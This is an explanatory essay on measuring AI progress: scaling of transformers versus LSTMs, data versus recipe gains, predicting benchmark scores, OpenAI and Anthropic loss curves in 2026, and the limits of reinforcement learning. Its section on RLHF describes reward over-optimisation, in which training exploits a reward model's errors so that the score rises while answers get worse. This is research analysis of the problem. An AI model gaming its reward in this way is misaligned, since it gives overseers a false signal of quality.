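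Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows with scale. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one loss threshold and 29 times to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, they estimate that the switch to the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold total gain at that scale, measured logarithmically.

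Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond their largest transformer, which had 29 million parameters, and the effect of a small error in either exponent grows with every tenfold increase in scale. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. But the exact factors depend heavily on how well they tuned the LSTM, a design that few researchers have tried to scale.

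If the finding is right, the usual residual can mislead anyone looking for a plateau. For example, a series of ever-larger transformers might all include the same innovation, worth a constant factor of 2. The training method makes no progress after that one gain when measured against an ordinary transformer, but its efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because each larger model benefits more from the old switch to transformers. This apparent progress would end if compute stopped growing, even if researchers were finding new ideas as fast as ever. An analyst would then see algorithmic progress stall along with compute, although the pause in compute was the only cause.

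*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements favoured large scales but suggests another reason. Developers were scaling up compute, so they may have looked for algorithms that would help most at larger scales. During a long pause in compute growth, they might look for different ones, and progress at a fixed scale could then be faster than the historical record suggests.

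### Better text or better models?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most of the gains usually credited to software might come from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued this, while noting signs that new network designs and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with different datasets, but cite one that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published in September 2026.

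Patel and Han chose one publicly documented recipe for building and training a model, and one public dataset, for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Pairing every recipe with every dataset gives 49 combinations. If a 2019 recipe does much better when trained on 2025 text than on 2019 text, the improvement must come from the text.

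The researchers trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, using the same tokenizer, and searched for the best model size at each budget. Loss on a single test text would have favoured models trained on similar text, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each recipe or dataset, they then calculated how much less compute it needed than the 2019 version to reach the same score.

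At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The yearly figures show how the gains combine:

| Source of improvement | Gain a year | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipes | 1.24 times | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Data | 1.51 times | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Both together | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But the separate savings in compute, 12-fold and 3.7-fold, don't multiply to give a 44-fold saving. The joint gain is 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also found a combined gain much smaller than the product of the separate gains.

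The 2025 recipe and dataset did well, but the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, surprisingly did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think that little of the Pile's specialised text helps with OLMES. They trained each of the 49 combinations only once and could not tune every recipe fully, so they expect the real uncertainty about the model gains to be larger than their ranges.

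The split may look very different at the frontier. A run of 10^27 operations, the size that would have continued the earlier GPT trend, is a hundred million times larger than the largest run in the experiment. Many model improvements keep large runs stable or let them fit on the available hardware. Small runs gain little from these improvements, so the experiment probably understates the value of model research. The comparison also leaves out how the transformer's advantage grows with scale, because the 2019 recipe already used a transformer.

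Careful filtering may matter less for large models than for small ones. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one can learn from almost any useful text and needs far more of it. If the developer filters too strictly, the model has to train repeatedly on the text that is left. The choice of benchmark also matters, since different datasets would probably give the best results on programming tests.

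The experiment's most important gap for pretraining's future is synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from selecting within it are limited. If synthetic data can't extend that collection, the largest source of gains in the experiment will run out. Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to expect this, but they didn't test it.

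### From loss to task scores

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss is of little use for predicting whether the model can do a given task. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces where the predictability disappears, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.03, so it answers incorrectly. A larger model doubles the probability of the right answer to 0.04, which greatly reduces the loss on that answer. The larger model answers correctly if the wrong option's probability rises to 0.035, but still answers incorrectly if it rises to 0.06. A scaling law for the right answer can't distinguish these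 cases, because the right answer's probability is 0.04 in both.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence, didn't restore the predictability.

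Whole benchmarks behave better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The formula has no floor because it assumes that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right. It also produces an S-curve even when the returns to compute do not change. With an α of 0.2, a benchmark score that starts at 6% rises to 18%, 33%, 50%, 65%, 76% and 84% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The last step adds half as many points as the largest one, although the model still follows its curve exactly.

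They tested the formula by fitting it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula that allows one bend had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so allowing a bend brought no overall advantage.

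These results don't contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who studied individual questions. Averaging over a benchmark cancels much of the noise. Krajewski and colleagues also controlled the data and training method, which an outsider comparing different companies' models can't do.

The Apple study also compared its direct method with the usual two-stage one, which predicts the loss, or a similar quantity, from compute and then predicts the score from that. The direct method was more accurate because errors in the first stage carry over into the second. But predicting the loss is still useful for detecting saturation, because it helps locate the cause when a new model's score is lower than predicted. If the loss is also worse than predicted, the problem lies in pretraining or its inputs. The link between loss and score has changed if the loss matches the prediction.

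That link can weaken as models grow. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that a model trained on general web text improves at everything in that text, including forum posts and celebrity gossip. At first this also helps with mathematics. Later, most of the remaining improvement in loss may come from patterns that don't help solve new problems. The loss would keep following its scaling law while the gains in mathematics became very small. Training on text chosen for the desired skills could make those gains larger again.

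## The reported pretraining plateau of 2023 to 2025 and the figures published in 2026

From 2023 to 2025 the leading companies published neither the loss of their base models nor the compute used to train them, so people relied on leaks, product launches and benchmark scores to argue about whether pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released its loss curve in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. The compute figures are still unpublished, but the curves let us check much of what people believed at the time.

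### The reports of late 2024

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had disappointed some of the staff who tested it. They found it better than GPT-4, but the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it might not be better at programming at all. Two days later, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His remark was widely repeated because he had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the earliest advocates of scaling. Bloomberg then reported that new models from Google and Anthropic were also falling short of the companies' hopes.

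Company leaders denied that there was a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected scaling to continue. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for training, told investors that the scaling of pretraining was intact. All three had a financial interest in that answer. Sutskever also had a financial interest in the debate, because he had just founded a company that was looking for a different route.

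The leak about Orion is weaker evidence of saturation than it seemed. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while Orion, which became GPT-4.5, used about ten times as much as GPT-4. On the hypothetical curve from the previous section, with an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase removes 19% of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes 11%. The testers should therefore have expected a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if the returns to pretraining had not changed.

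In December 2024, in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever made a different argument, that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. This forecast of a text shortage doesn't explain Orion very well, because such a shortage has little effect on the loss over a single tenfold increase in compute. But newspapers and commentators often treated the shortage and the disappointing model as one story, and many readers concluded that the technique itself was finished.

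### How people read GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI's own launch figures compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
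| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

Sceptics looked at the last two rows, where a cheap reasoning model was far ahead of the largest model OpenAI had trained, so the extra compute seemed to have achieved very little. Karpathy, who had early access, found GPT-4.5 slightly better than GPT-4 at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. But he noted that each half step in OpenAI's version numbers stands for roughly ten times the pretraining compute, and thought the improvement was about what one should expect from that.

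The comparison with o3-mini is good evidence about which technique offered more for the money, but weak evidence about whether pretraining had departed from its returns curve. Testing that requires a comparison with smaller models trained in a similar way. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row and was far ahead of o3-mini on factual recall, which depends heavily on what a model has absorbed from text. As described earlier, tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with a curve drawn through Meta's models and found it on or slightly above the trend.

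OpenAI's next decisions nevertheless seemed to confirm the sceptics' view. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service that summer, and its next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Outside observers couldn't tell from this why OpenAI had stopped making its models bigger.

### The loss curve OpenAI published

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models over time, because of a proposal to use loss in shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood. The figures cover 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

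Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they are nearly three years apart. The exception in that period is GPT-4.5, whose clearly better loss Mowshowitz attributes to its size. Loss starts to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's, and the internal model's is lower still.

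METR's analysis of the same figures, published two days later, fits two straight lines that meet at a date chosen from the data. In this fit, mentioned at the start, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of the calculation. At these rates, the fitted loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.06 in the almost three years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to February 2026, and by about twice as much, 0.12, in the nine months to mid-November 2026.

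The ratio of 7.1 between the two slopes is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The steep slope covers nine months and is based on only a few models. The ratio is also sensitive to the shallow slope. Lowering that slope from 0.022 to 0.016 would raise the ratio to almost ten, even if the recent models performed no better.

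Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5's loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. A chart of the best loss at each date would therefore show an improvement in February 2025, then little or no progress for more than a year, and then a rapid fall in loss. The press reported the plateau in November 2024, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model and its best base model up to then. The plateau was real for OpenAI's ordinary models, where it had lasted since GPT-4, but it had not begun for the largest one.

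### Two ways to improve on GPT-4o

In the year after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, OpenAI tried two ways of improving on it. GPT-4.5 used a much larger pretraining run. The reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, and its gains came mostly from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI. Lorica gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, which appear from their size to be on the same scale. If so, GPT-4.5 scored between the two.

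| Model | Main change from GPT-4o | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | about the same as GPT-4 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | larger pretraining run | clearly lower | 138 |
| o3 | reasoning | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

The larger pretraining run gained about 11 points and reasoning gained 22. A developer allocating its next batch of chips would have chosen reasoning, even if pretraining was working exactly as before. A larger model also makes reasoning more expensive, because each step of a long chain of thought costs more to run.

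GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a similar pair. At OpenAI's average pace in the earlier table, the Pro version of GPT-5.5 would be at about 162 points. The two models' losses are similar, so almost all of the 24-point gap between them must come from something the loss doesn't measure. Some of the gap comes from inference compute, since the Pro version runs for much longer before answering.

These pairs don't show that pretraining was unimportant. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts that the model already makes, and GPT-4o's base model was good enough to make them. A much weaker one with the same later training would probably have gained less than 22 points.

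### Is the bend in the curve real?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Such an artefact could arise in several ways, which affect different parts of the curve.

A change of tokenizer may make the models' losses hard to compare. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the difference. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to split a text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4o and GPT-4 predict a file equally well, but the newer tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for it. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token would then equal 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96, per GPT-4o token.

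An uncorrected difference of this size would hide an improvement of 0.05, nearly as much as METR's line falls from GPT-4 to the break. The tokenizer could therefore explain much of the apparent lack of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI's later models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, shared a tokenizer, it can't explain why they improved so little. It also can't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI then switched to a tokenizer that cuts code into smaller pieces. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

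Testing on code could instead exaggerate the recent improvement. Ord points out that newer models train with more emphasis on code. If a developer doubles the share of code in its training text, the loss on code will fall faster than the loss on everything else, even if the training method is no better. Raschka, who takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining never plateaued, lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains.

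Ivanov tested part of this objection on the 19 open-weight models described earlier, measuring their loss on web pages, code and a mix of miscellaneous text. Each of these three mixes contained three datasets, all newer than anything the models could have trained on. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the estimate of progress at a fixed loss hardly depended on which mix was used. The agreement was sometimes weaker on individual datasets.

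This strong correlation makes it less likely that code gives a completely misleading ranking of models. But it was predictable, because Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and large models usually predict every kind of text better than small ones. A single company could still have lowered its loss on code by an extra 0.05 by changing its training mix, without disturbing the correlation. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

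OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of held-out text. The more worrying possibility is that this text is unrepresentative. If recent OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, for example, newer base models might predict it well because they had learned from similar code. Random error from the small sample is probably a lesser problem, because all the models predicted the same files. An unusually hard file raises every model's loss, but it changes the differences between models much less.

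The dates also distort the chart, because it places models by when OpenAI released or evaluated them, and the time between pretraining and release varies. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Suppose OpenAI finishes pretraining two base models a year apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after two. They will be only seven months apart on the chart, so the loss will seem to fall 1.7 times as fast as it did, which is a sizeable error but far short of a factor of seven.

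Together, these problems could make the period before 2026 look flatter than it was and the period after it look steeper. Only several of them acting in the same direction could produce the whole bend. Anthropic's curve comes from different models and different text, which also makes it unlikely that the bend is purely an artefact.

### Anthropic's loss kept falling

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's curve. According to Techkoll, METR then updated its analysis and thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference seems to lie in the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's continued to fall.

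The two companies measured their models on different text, and some text is easier to predict, so the loss values don't show which company has the better base models. A file full of repeated boilerplate, for example, has a low loss under any decent model. The rates of improvement aren't directly comparable either. If one company's test text has twice as much reducible loss as the other's, the same 10% reduction in reducible loss looks twice as large on its chart. The timing of a change is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the units.

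Anthropic's curve is the best evidence against the idea that pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024. Such a limit, or an industry-wide shortage of useful text, should have affected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The companies' benchmark scores are consistent with a slowdown at OpenAI that Anthropic did not share. Anthropic gained 12 points a year on the ECI between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which reasons at length, while OpenAI gained only 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

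Anthropic may have lowered its loss by using better data or methods at a similar scale, so the falling loss doesn't show that it kept finding larger models worth training. Brute scaling could therefore have become disappointing at both companies, even though pretraining was still improving at one of them.

### Exhaustion, a pause or two years of failed attempts

If pretraining was not exhausted, two other explanations for OpenAI's nearly flat loss fit the general course of events. OpenAI may have deliberately put its compute into reasoning rather than pretraining, or it may have tried to train better base models and failed.

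gw argues for failure in a comment written within hours of METR's analysis. By this account it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company then solved its problems with a model code-named Spud, in about March 2026, and applied two years of ordinary research progress all at once. By then it also had far more chips than its recent training runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for another one.

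Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave this account some support well before the loss figures came out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that he described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort and as "a beginning point". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to years of research and large bets in reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining. Both statements were made to promote new products, but they match the timing of the loss curve.

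A rough calculation shows whether the story is plausible in size. At the slow rate, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would have fallen to about 0.85 by February 2026, and at the fast rate it would then have reached 0.73 by mid-November. Assume a floor of 0.40, so that the reducible loss falls from 0.45 to 0.33. How much extra compute this takes depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Effective compute needed | Share from two years of better methods | Share left for more compute |
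|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (imaginary example) | 494 times | 8 times | 62 times |
| 0.093 (measured on small models) | 28 times | 8 times | 3.5 times |

The third column is based on the assumption that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The calculation doesn't account for any of that progress that OpenAI had already used before 2026. A modest increase in compute is enough with the larger exponent, but with the smaller one OpenAI would have needed a run about 60 times as large as its earlier ones, which is hard to imagine but not impossible for a company that had paused for so long. gw's account therefore passes this test, but many other accounts would too. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would narrow the range a great deal.

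GPT-4.5 is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of gw's story, in which OpenAI failed to scale, because scaling up did lower the loss. A reasonable interpretation is that OpenAI failed to produce a large base model it could afford to build on. GPT-4.5 was too expensive to offer widely, and reinforcement learning on top of it would have required huge numbers of long, costly attempts. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 reached a similar loss in a form OpenAI was willing to sell as its flagship.

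On this reading, a deliberate pause and a failure are hard to tell apart. A company is more willing to use its compute on reasoning when its large runs are disappointing or unaffordable, and success with reasoning makes fixing those runs less urgent. OpenAI's records of its unsuccessful runs would show how much each mattered, but outsiders can see only the models it chose to release.

The speed-up at Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's troubles don't fully explain 2026, because Anthropic had no comparable flat period to recover from. If Anthropic's loss really began to fall faster too, the two companies probably shared some cause, such as better methods that spread between them or AI systems that speed up research. OpenAI's gains from catching up should end once it runs out of unused ideas and chips. gw's account therefore implies that the loss will fall more slowly in 2027, which a lasting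 speed-up in research would not.

The 2026 figures are easier to reconcile with Sutskever's prediction at NeurIPS than with the remark to Reuters. He predicted that pretraining as it was known in 2024 would end, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the 2026 runs resemble the earlier ones. If OpenAI trained its new base models largely on text written by other models, for example, the earlier method may well have reached its limit. The figures contradict many people's stronger conclusion that pretraining would bring no further improvement.

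### Why the composite indices showed no break in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall several times as fast in early 2026, but METR finds no change of pace at that time in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. In 2024, OpenAI's ECI scores began to climb much faster while its loss was almost flat. METR expects the loss to be related to at least some aspects of intelligence, so a change of pace in one measure should be at least partly visible in the other.

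The expected size of that trace depends on how many index points a given reduction in loss adds, which nobody has measured for OpenAI's models. The next table uses three assumed values. Its waiting times come from the formula in the section on trend breaks, again with a new record every 53 days.

| Points gained per 0.01 of loss | Points a year from loss, before | Points a year from loss, after | Time needed to detect the change |
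|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 5 months |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 3 to 4 months |

If the lowest value is right, the break may already be in the index but hidden by noise. OpenAI alone sets records less often than every 53 days, so detecting it would take longer than the table shows. The models with the greatest improvements in loss also came out late in the year. GPT-5.5 had only caught up with GPT-4.5. But with the higher values, a speed-up should have been visible by the autumn, unless something offset it.

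METR published a possible explanation on December 5, 2026. According to Techkoll, the note is by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, and METR describes such notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports. It suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model can get much better at this with hardly any change in its pretraining loss. The ECI and the MCI let models use as many tokens as they find helpful, so scores depend on this skill as well as the quality of the base model. The contribution of each to the gains in OpenAI's models would then have changed over time.

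Three imaginary models, released a year apart, show how this could produce a steady line:

| Model | Score with 100 output tokens | Gain for each tenfold increase in tokens | Score with 100,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 2 | 126 |
| B | 122 | 6 | 140 |
| C | 130 | 8 | 154 |

With a limit of 100,000 tokens, the index rises by 14 points each year. Between A and B, better use of tokens adds 12 points and a better starting point adds 2. Between B and C, better use of tokens adds only 6 and the starting point adds 8. With a limit of 100 tokens, the same models would show slow progress followed by a clear acceleration, similar to OpenAI's loss curve. Researchers can therefore test METR's explanation by running OpenAI's models at several fixed token limits and comparing the trends.

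OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra fit part of this explanation. The company reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks, while using substantially fewer output tokens. On simulated computer tasks, it scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes. An index that records only the best score at any length doesn't measure this reduction in time. But OpenAI also changed the model's reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the saving to pretraining.

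Benchmark ceilings could also be holding the indices down. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on a set of scientific programming tasks, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gained only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, where Sol had already scored 94.6%. Another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, rose from 60.9 to 61.2, so anyone following only that index would have seen almost no change between the two models.

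METR's account requires an awkward coincidence. For the total to stay on a straight line, the gains from better use of tokens must have slowed just as the gains from pretraining sped up. With the middle value in the earlier table, the gains from token use would have had to shrink by nearly 7 points a year. This could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute back to pretraining, or if reasoning had begun to reach its own limits. In the second case, reinforcement learning would have stalled in 2026 without the stall showing in the index, just as the flat loss of OpenAI's base models had not shown in it before. The indices alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

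### What an outsider could have known in 2025

By the end of 2025, a careful outsider could have rejected the claim that GPT-4.5 proved pretraining was exhausted, because its compute was roughly known, its scores were public, and tmychow's comparison put it on the expected trend. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was a good reason to expect little progress from OpenAI's pretraining for a while, whatever the returns to additional compute. The models' prices and the success of o1 and o3 suggested why OpenAI had made that choice. Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which implied that the pause in scaling would be temporary.

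The same outsider couldn't have known that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and its ordinary models of 2025, or that Anthropic's had continued to fall. A flat curve at one company and a falling one at another suggest a problem with the first company's runs or priorities. From the outside, both companies' reasoning models looked like part of the same general shift away from pretraining. Raschka was already arguing in 2025 that pretraining had not plateaued, but had no loss figures from a closed laboratory to show it.

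Outsiders also could not have predicted when the recovery would come, because that depended on when OpenAI would have the chips, fix its training problems and decide that a larger base model was worth the cost. Pachocki was in a much better position to judge. At the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as The Decoder reports. Executives say such things at many launches, and a reader without the loss figures had no good way to tell that this time the promise was well founded.

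A forecaster in 2025 who knew that the loss would fall by 0.12 in 2026 could have ruled out that pretraining was exhausted, but would still have had to guess what the new models would be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

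## Finding the limits of reinforcement learning and inference compute

If reinforcement learning approached a limit in 2026, faster progress in pretraining could have masked it in the composite indices. Outsiders can't easily check this, because no leading company publishes a returns curve for its reinforcement learning. The best evidence comes from experiments on smaller models, and the oldest of it concerns RLHF.

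### When a preference score stops tracking quality

The reward model, the learned scorer in RLHF, makes mistakes. For instance, it may overrate long answers. Training increasingly exploits these mistakes, and eventually the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked how the gold score changed. In best-of-n sampling,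 the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

As a measure of how much optimisation had taken place, they used the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the optimised ones, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If d is its square root, the gain in the gold score is:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

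The constant α reflects how much the optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula can be expressed in terms of n, the number of answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gains about 0.75, and picking the best of 148 gains 1.0. Picking the best of 22,000 takes thousands of times as much computation as picking the best of 6, but gains the same 0.75. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000.

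The height of the peak depends on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the same reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well.

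A developer can detect a plateau in RLHF when the reward model's score keeps rising while new human ratings level off and then fall. The developer can stop there, or collect human comparisons of the current model's answers and train a better reward model on them. If the new reward model raises the peak in human ratings as much as earlier upgrades did, the plateau came from the old reward model, and RLHF can still produce further gains.

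Outsiders see much less, because a sensible developer releases the model from near the peak, and the public sees only that one point on each curve. If two releases get similar human ratings, RLHF may have saturated, or the developer may have kept the same reward model and spent its money elsewhere. Answers that grow longer without getting better are a reason to suspect saturation, since smaller models in the study of direct methods relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

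### The ceiling of a reinforcement learning run

RLVR's automatic checks remove the main cause of this downturn, so its curve should flatten instead. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri and colleagues, describes it with this S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the average success rate on problems held out from training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting success rate. The ceiling, A, is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint, C_mid, is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A. The slope, B, determines how abruptly the success rate rises as compute increases.

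For example, a run that starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a slope of 2, would gain 9 points when compute doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours, and 9 more at the next doubling. The third doubling would add 4 points and the fourth would add 1. Someone who had seen only the first two doublings might well expect the third to add 9 points too.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing the formula, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same training gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02. These are good forecasts, but they extend to only two or three times the compute used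 for the fit, while according to OpenAI, o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1.

The ceilings also depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A laboratory that saw its curve flatten at 0.52 could have mistaken the effect of rounding errors for the limit of reinforcement learning. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a recipe that looks worse in a short test may be the better one. In some runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the success rate on held-out training problems was still rising. An outsider with only the benchmarks would have reported a plateau that was absent from the laboratory's own curve.

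Estimating the ceiling early is hard for the same reason as with time horizons. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does not estimate one for most of its runs, because they ended long before saturation, and instead fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the results differed in a way that nothing in the first 200 steps had revealed. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a second copy of the same base model, trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems, flattened as the S-curve predicted.

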